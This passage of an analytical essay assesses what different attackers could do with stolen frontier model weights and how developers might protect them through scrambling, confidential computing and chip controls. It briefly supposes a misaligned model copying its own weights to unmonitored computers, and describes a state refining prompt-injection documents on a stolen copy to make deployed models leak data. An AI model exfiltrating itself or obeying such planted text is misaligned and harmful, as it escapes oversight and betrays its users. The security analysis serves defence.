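|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with frontier laboratories | Large numbers of chips, serving engineers, post-training teams | As many chips as the American developers; the original training recipe | Its own models, improved by distillation | All four, with scale limited by chips |
| State without them | An intelligence service, money, some engineers, up to a few thousand chips | Experienced training teams; a secure supply of chips | Open-weight models | Runs it, and probably matches the developer for selected users |
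| Rival company | Chips, staff, customers, its own scaffolding | A legal way to use the model | Its own models, paid access, distillation | All four in principle, but only in secret |
| Criminal or terrorist group | A server or two, public software, a few skilled people | Specialists, thorough tests, many chips | Open-weight models without refusals | Runs it; may fall short of the developer's results |
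| Someone who publishes the weights | A way to distribute the file | Nearly everything else | Existing open-weight models | None personally; other people can reach all four |

Banerjee adds a sixth possibility, that a misaligned model copies its own weights to computers nobody monitors. The model would need chips and an inference engine, as a human thief would.

### A state with its own laboratories

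According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Using the average in the formula above, a theft on release day followed by one month of work would leave China six useful months.

In the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That was more plausible soon after GPT-4's long lead. The recent figures suggest a gain of months for China, unless the stolen model speeds up research enough for the advantage to grow.

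The value also depends on how China would use the model. Ord's argument about running costs applies if the government offers the model to the whole economy, because the chips to run it would have to come from Chinese developers. An intelligence service that gave the model to a few hundred analysts would need very few chips.

A state could also use the weights against people who rely on the original. Its engineers could test huge numbers of misleading documents on their private copy until they found one that reliably made the model leak data or ignore its instructions. Doing this through the developer's service would leave a record. The copy would remain useful for this as long as American companies and agencies used the model, even after open-weight models caught up.

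The most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee thinks this is where stealing weights has decent value, and AI 2027 describes such a theft in detail. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published this forecast in April 2025 as a story about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

AI 2027 describes a fictional scenario in which the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain in mid-2026. OpenBrain's model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI, and stealing the model would speed up Chinese research by nearly as much. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, because they think they may get only one chance before OpenBrain notices the theft and tightens its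 security.

They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of algorithmic progress. Waiting could make sense because each month with Agent-1 adds half a month of progress, while each month with Agent-2 adds two, so two months with Agent-2 add as much as eight with Agent-1. Waiting would be a mistake only if it made the theft much more likely to fail.

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over a mixture of weaker chips, some of which can't run CUDA software. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-2 helps solve these problems, so that within a month or so DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

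By August, DeepCent has put Agent-2 through further post-training, but it makes progress at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. It is now two months behind instead of six, but the gap in ability has grown because OpenBrain's newer models have raised its own pace from 10 to 25 times the unaided rate. At those rates, two months contain 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, while the earlier six-month gap contained about nine. OpenBrain has also improved its security, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on.

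*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it can't count as evidence that a theft would go this way. The forecasters later stressed that they don't know when such powerful AI will arrive, and that 2027 was their most likely year, earlier than their median estimates. However, their forecast that China would have computing power equivalent to three million H100s by mid-2026 is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of about 2.7 million.

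They also expected almost half of that computing power to serve one national project by then. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others still train competing models, so a real DeepCent would have fewer chips than the fictional one. The estimate of one month to get the model running efficiently is optimistic by past standards, since the SGLang team took nine weeks with DeepSeek's published design. However, a model that could triple the speed of AI research might well do the work faster.

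### A state without laboratories

In *AI 2027*, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2, but it starts too late and fails. Its spies regularly obtain American algorithmic secrets, which aren't very useful to a country with no major AI project. Weights would be more useful, because running a finished model takes far fewer people and chips than training one.

The country could rent or buy a few servers and give the model to its hackers and intelligence analysts. It couldn't safely do secret work through a paid account, because the developer could see the requests and cut off access. But a free open-weight model on the same servers would be just as private, and would probably be good enough for sorting and translating intercepted messages. The stolen model's extra ability could matter more for finding unknown flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3,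 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with a general average of four months.

Instead of stealing a model, such a state might buy one from a thief. Banerjee suggests that some countries might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts that the price would be that high, because free models are only a few months behind, the buyer couldn't make money by selling access, and the buyer would learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. He expects only countries racing to build the most advanced AI to be interested, and those are the countries best able to steal a model themselves. The seller can also copy the file repeatedly, so no buyer could be sure of having the only copy.

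### A rival company

A leading American developer would gain little from stealing a competitor's released model. The typical lead is seven weeks, and the developer's engineers might need most of that time to adapt the model to their own serving system. They can already test the competitor's product through an ordinary account. The weights would still help them train their own models, since they could see the model's full output probabilities, but many employees would have to know about the theft or deliberately ignore signs of it. If the theft came out, the company could face an expensive lawsuit like the ones TSMC brought against SMIC.

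Selling access to the stolen model looks even worse. Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because OpenAI has more chips and spreads its costs over many more users. The exception is an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale, but he expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model, which it could sell for less than the thief because of its larger scale.

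The transfer stations suggest a possible exception to this argument. Some customers in China go to considerable trouble to use American models, and a company there could offer them a stolen one with no risk of the American developer blocking their accounts. Criminals might also pay for a model without refusals. Both groups can use open-weight models instead, so the thief could charge only for the difference in quality. The developer could also recognise its model if the service were sold openly.

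The law is a smaller obstacle for a Chinese company, but distillation is a stronger alternative to theft. The company can improve its own model by training it on the outputs of a competitor's latest release, then sell the result openly. It would have more reason to steal a model that the American developer has not released, because it can't collect that model's outputs.

### Criminals and terrorists

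Criminals who want money can already do a lot with free models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

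Such a group could remove an open-weight model's refusals for a few thousand dollars. Stealing a closed model would give the group perhaps half a year's advantage in hacking, at much greater expense and risk. The group could also try to make money by offering the file to a state or threatening the developer with publication. Neither requires getting the model to work, so even a criminal who lacks everything else needed to use the model might have a reason to steal it.

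Terrorists could be interested in a single dangerous ability, such as help with a biological weapon. Nevo distinguishes this from economic competition. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, he said that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it doesn't matter to him that its developer has an even better one a few months later. The newer model doesn't make the old copy less dangerous. A group with such a goal could also accept spending months getting the model to run, and would need only one copy.

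The argument is convincing for newer closed models, but open-weight models complicate it. If open-weight models reach the same dangerous ability six months later, the theft only brings the danger forward by six months. The theft would matter for longer if open-weight developers decided not to release models with that ability. Those six months could also matter if governments and companies were using them to prepare.

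The value of a stolen model also depends on how fast defences improve. Newer models can find and repair the software flaws that an older stolen model would exploit, so the stolen model's value to a hacker should fall over time. That decline may be gradual, because repairs reach users slowly, as the Firefox result showed. A software update can't protect a population from a new disease, so Nevo's view is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

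A small group would also find it harder to tell good answers from bad ones. A slightly faulty copy might write convincing but wrong laboratory instructions, and amateurs might not notice. A terrorist group would still need materials, a laboratory and people with practical skill. These obstacles make a particular group less likely to succeed, but the harm could be so great that even a small chance of success would be serious.

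### Someone who publishes the weights

A person who releases the file for ideological reasons doesn't need to run the model or know how it works. Banerjee imagines activists who believe everyone should have access to powerful AI. Their gain is political, so the formula for the other attackers is little help in estimating how strongly these activists would want the weights.

If the stolen weights are published, the other attackers can use the model without stealing it and can share the work of supplying whatever else it needs. After LLaMA leaked, outsiders took two weeks to get it running on laptops and to train a version that followed instructions. One person who knew the right chat format or a missing constant could save thousands of others the trouble of finding it. Criminals and terrorists would benefit most from this help because they have the fewest specialists.

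Getting a stolen frontier model running today might take longer than it did with LLaMA, which was small and whose code was already public. A trillion-weight model needs servers, and companies that contribute to vLLM or SGLang would probably refuse to support an obviously stolen model. Anonymous programmers could make private versions of those engines instead. Compressing the model would then let more people run it, with some loss of quality.

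A published copy also becomes the best open-weight model on the day it appears. Anyone can then download it for free, so a second theft of the same model would be worthless. Researchers and security teams could use the copy if they were willing to take the legal risk, and the countries with the most chips could run it for the most people.

Banerjee doubts that a state would publish a model it had stolen, because admitting to the theft would damage its diplomatic relations. The state would also give up its advantage over every other country that lacked the model. A government far behind might accept these losses to hurt the leader. It could post the file anonymously, but the developer would recognise its model and investigators would start looking for the thief.

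## Whether developers can make stolen weights harder to use

All of these attackers initially lack something they need, and a developer might try to keep it from them. It can guard the small files that go with the weights, or store the weights in a form that only its own machines can use. Governments can restrict the supply of chips. Whether these measures help depends on how likely someone who can steal the weights is to get past them too.

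### Keeping the small files secret

A model's settings, tokenizer and chat template take up a few tens of megabytes at most, so they are much harder to contain than the weights. RAND suggests that researchers could run any code they like on a server holding the weights if the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out two terabytes of weights would take about 570 years. Sending out a ten-megabyte tokenizer would take 25 hours, and Llama 3 8B's settings file would take about six seconds.

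Dean makes a similar comparison in his security forecast for *AI 2027*. Stealing a frontier model means moving about two terabytes in a month, while one kilobyte could hold a tenth of the month's most important research secrets. Those figures give a ratio of two billion to one, though the forecast puts it at about a million to one. Dean is writing about new research ideas, not tokenizers or settings files, but a model's architecture can also be described in a few kilobytes.

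He estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading developer have broad access to its research secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He also assumes that 0.5% of such employees are spies or under coercion, roughly the rate of spying in the wartime atomic bomb project. If that risk applied independently to each person, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99% with 1,000 people, 39% with 100 and 10% with 20. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few tens of people to have access to the weights. A developer could hardly restrict knowledge of the architecture that tightly, because its researchers and serving engineers work with it every day.

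OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the repository.

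OpenAI says the repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. If so, someone who copied the main repository might still lack the architecture. But design details can also leak through conversation. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), an intruder took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal staff forum in 2023 without reaching the systems where the company builds and stores its models. A thief with only the weights could use such details, even if someone else had stolen them a year earlier.

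Secrecy also slows the developer down. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If tighter access made research 5% slower, the developer would lose about 0.6 months of progress a year. That is small compared with the average seven-month gap that a theft could close for China, but it is more than a third of the typical seven-week lead at the frontier. Precautions that are worthwhile for the developer's country can therefore be bad for the company that takes them.

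### Why security engineers don't count on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a system works, and changing it after a leak is slow, but a key can be known to very few people and replaced in minutes. A secret architecture has neither advantage. Training fits the weights to one architecture, so a developer who discovers a leak can't simply switch to another, and a new design wouldn't make a copy that a thief already has any harder to use.

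RAND's advice on testing follows the same principle. To withstand criminal groups and insiders, a developer should hire expert attackers and give them the system's design, its code and an employee's login. It should also have two independent layers of security and test each one as if the other had failed. To withstand the most capable states, RAND recommends eight layers. It also advises developers to treat the details of their defences as sensitive, since secrecy may slow an attacker down. But a secret architecture couldn't count as one of the layers, because the developer would give it to the testers.

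### Scrambling the weights

Some researchers have tried to build a key into the weights themselves. Suppose a token's list of numbers is (2, 1), and a small tensor turns it into three numbers:

$$(2,\ 1)\begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\\2&5&1\end{pmatrix}=(4,\ 5,\ 7)$$

Before storing the tensor, the developer secretly moves its last column to the front. The same multiplication now gives (7, 4, 5). The next tensor is built to take the 4 first, so it produces wrong results, and the errors spread through the later layers. Someone who knows the key can put the numbers back in order and get correct results. For a tensor with 14,336 columns, the number of possible orders has over 53,000 digits.

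Shuffling the weights lets a chip do the heavy multiplication without ever holding them in their proper order. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) shuffles the weights of transformer layers to protect models that run outside the developer's data centres. *LLA* (2025) shuffles the values that damage the model most when they are out of order, and puts the key inside the AI chip. An earlier scheme, *Deep-Lock* (2020), used a secret key to alter every weight.

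*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken several prominent published scrambling schemes. It proposes a stronger scheme but doesn't claim that it is secure in general. The paper's tests used models of up to 1.5 billion weights that developers had adapted from public ones, so the results don't settle how well scrambling would protect a closed model with a trillion weights. Still, a developer would be unwise to rely on a method with this record.

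Scrambling is also of limited use in a developer's own data centre. A system that answers users needs the key, so an intruder who controls the whole system may get the key along with the weights. Scrambling could help if the thief copies a backup stored without the key, but ordinary encryption would protect the backup better.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes locking a model with a key derived from the chip it runs on. One version counts how many clock cycles the chip takes to do a series of additions. The count has at most about a million possible values, which is very few for a key, and two Nvidia cards built on the same chip design gave identical counts. Such a lock might hinder a thief with Huawei chips but not one who rents the kind of chip the developer uses. A stronger version uses tiny manufacturing differences between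 individual chips. The developer would then presumably need a separately locked copy of the model for each chip, and a new copy whenever a chip failed.

For another lock, Clifford and colleagues train the model to lose accuracy when someone converts it to the wrong number format. This could hinder thieves who need to compress the model because they have few chips. But Clifford and colleagues estimate that undoing the lock would cost about as much as fine-tuning the model, and they stress that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

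### Weights that only approved machines can decrypt

Ordinary encryption makes the weight file look like random noise. RAND recommends a key of at least 256 bits, which has about $10^{77}$ possible values, far too many to try. Methods for calculating with encrypted weights exist but are still much too slow for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The developer therefore has to decrypt the weights before running the model, in a place where nobody can copy them.

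Confidential computing tries to let a machine run a model without exposing the decrypted weights. The hardware isolates part of the machine's memory, even from the operating system and the company that runs the data centre. As the machine starts, a security chip records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software that loads and signs the record. The machine sends this signed record, called an attestation, to a key server. If the record matches the approved software, the server releases the decryption key. The isolated part of the machine then decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only its answers.

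With confidential computing, someone who copies the encrypted weights can't use them without the key, even with the architecture, tokenizer and chat template, so the approach meets Kerckhoffs's standard. But if an intruder copies the weights after decryption, the copy works like any other. Confidential computing therefore makes it harder to steal usable weights, but doesn't limit what a thief can do with them.

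Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design the company was developing for Claude. Only a small program, the loader, can access the decrypted weights, and it runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the serving software can change often without endangering the weights. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage. Some of its AI chips didn't fully support confidential computing, so it planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security.

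Besides encryption, the method requires that the approved code not leak the weights and that the hardware maker's signing keys stay secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup could defeat these protections, and that their design covers only inference. Developers also use the weights for further training and for studying how the model works, and RAND notes that popular software for such research gives its users full access to the weights.

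Physical access is another weakness. SecurityWeek reports that academic researchers defeated Intel's and AMD's protections with a device attached to a server's memory, and that the same work can undermine Nvidia's. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. RAND's standard for resisting state hackers requires protection against such attacks, and confidential computing on GPUs did not provide it in 2024.

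Guards at a data centre can make up for some of this, but not when a customer runs the model on its own premises. NVIDIA nevertheless proposes confidential computing for that situation, with the developer delivering an encrypted model and keeping control of the weights. The company's *Confidential AI Solutions* page names Dell and SpaceXAI as users of the technology for models on customers' premises.

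The slowdown from confidential computing can be small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard inference software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also reports that calculations on the GPU barely slow down, but leaves open how much a complete serving system does. The delay comes from moving data between the protected machine and the GPU. Inference engines normally do several transfers at once while the GPU calculates, but confidential mode makes the transfers run one at a time.

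At the end of 2025, OpenAI's inference used computing power equal to about 850,000 H100s. At that scale, OpenAI would need about 17,000 more H100-equivalents to make up for a 2% loss and roughly 460,000 more to make up for a 35% loss.

### Restricting chips and checking cloud customers

A thief who knows everything about a stolen model may still lack the chips to run it for many users, and chips can't be leaked like a secret file. Export controls limit who can buy chips, and identity checks on cloud customers, similar to those banks use, could limit who can rent them. The table shows how these measures could affect the use of a stolen model that is as demanding to run as Mistral Large 4 and runs on H200s.

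| Use | Chips needed | Possible effect of export controls | Possible effect of cloud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for a small group | 8 to 16 | Almost none | Small, because the order looks ordinary |
| 10,000 agents | About 1,400 to 7,300 | Higher costs and delay, mainly for states with few chips | Providers could refuse the customer or cut it off |
| A million agents | About 140,000 to 730,000 | A limit on how widely a country can use the model | Renting abroad could no longer replace buying |

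China already has more than enough chips to run 10,000 agents, so export controls matter mainly if it wants to offer the model to its whole economy or train a successor. Even then, Chinese companies can currently rent chips abroad that American rules stop them from buying.

Cloud checks also conflict with confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want to prevent cloud providers from seeing a customer's weights or data, but the same protection would prevent a provider from noticing that a customer's model was stolen. Providers would instead have to judge customers by their identity and the size of their orders, and share this information with one another to notice a large project spread over several clouds.

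These measures do little to stop a small group with one harmful project, which needs at most a server or two. Checks strict enough to catch every customer using only eight chips would burden a huge number of universities and small companies. Chip controls cost developers little directly, but chipmakers lose sales and honest cloud customers face delays.

### What a delay is worth

A capable state could probably get past most of these barriers in time, but even a month's delay can matter. With open-weight models four months behind, a thief who steals the weights on release day and needs two months of work instead of one gets 25% of the possible benefit instead of 56%, a loss of more than half. Delay protects an unreleased model less. If the theft happens four months before release, the same extra month removes only about a quarter of the benefit.

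Delays from different barriers add up when the thief has to overcome them one after another. For example, the thief may need the tokenizer before testing a guess about the architecture. Barriers that the thief can work on at the same time cause only as much delay as the slowest one. If engineers need six weeks to work out the architecture while their colleagues need four weeks to find chips, the thief loses six weeks, and making the chips take two weeks longer to find wouldn't add to the delay. A thief who has solved these problems once will also find the next stolen model easier to use if the developer keeps the same design.

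A delay helps more if the developer knows about the theft. In Dean's forecast, the American government finds out within a month. If the thief needed three months rather than one to get the model running, the developer would then have two months to prepare instead of none. It could use its own copy to look for software flaws that the stolen copy might exploit, and get the most serious flaws repaired. RAND suggests placing fake copies of the weights where an intruder might find them, so that opening one raises an alarm, though many experts doubt that such traps work.

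A delay of a few months reduces the danger from terrorists who want a biological weapon only if governments use the time, for instance to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment.
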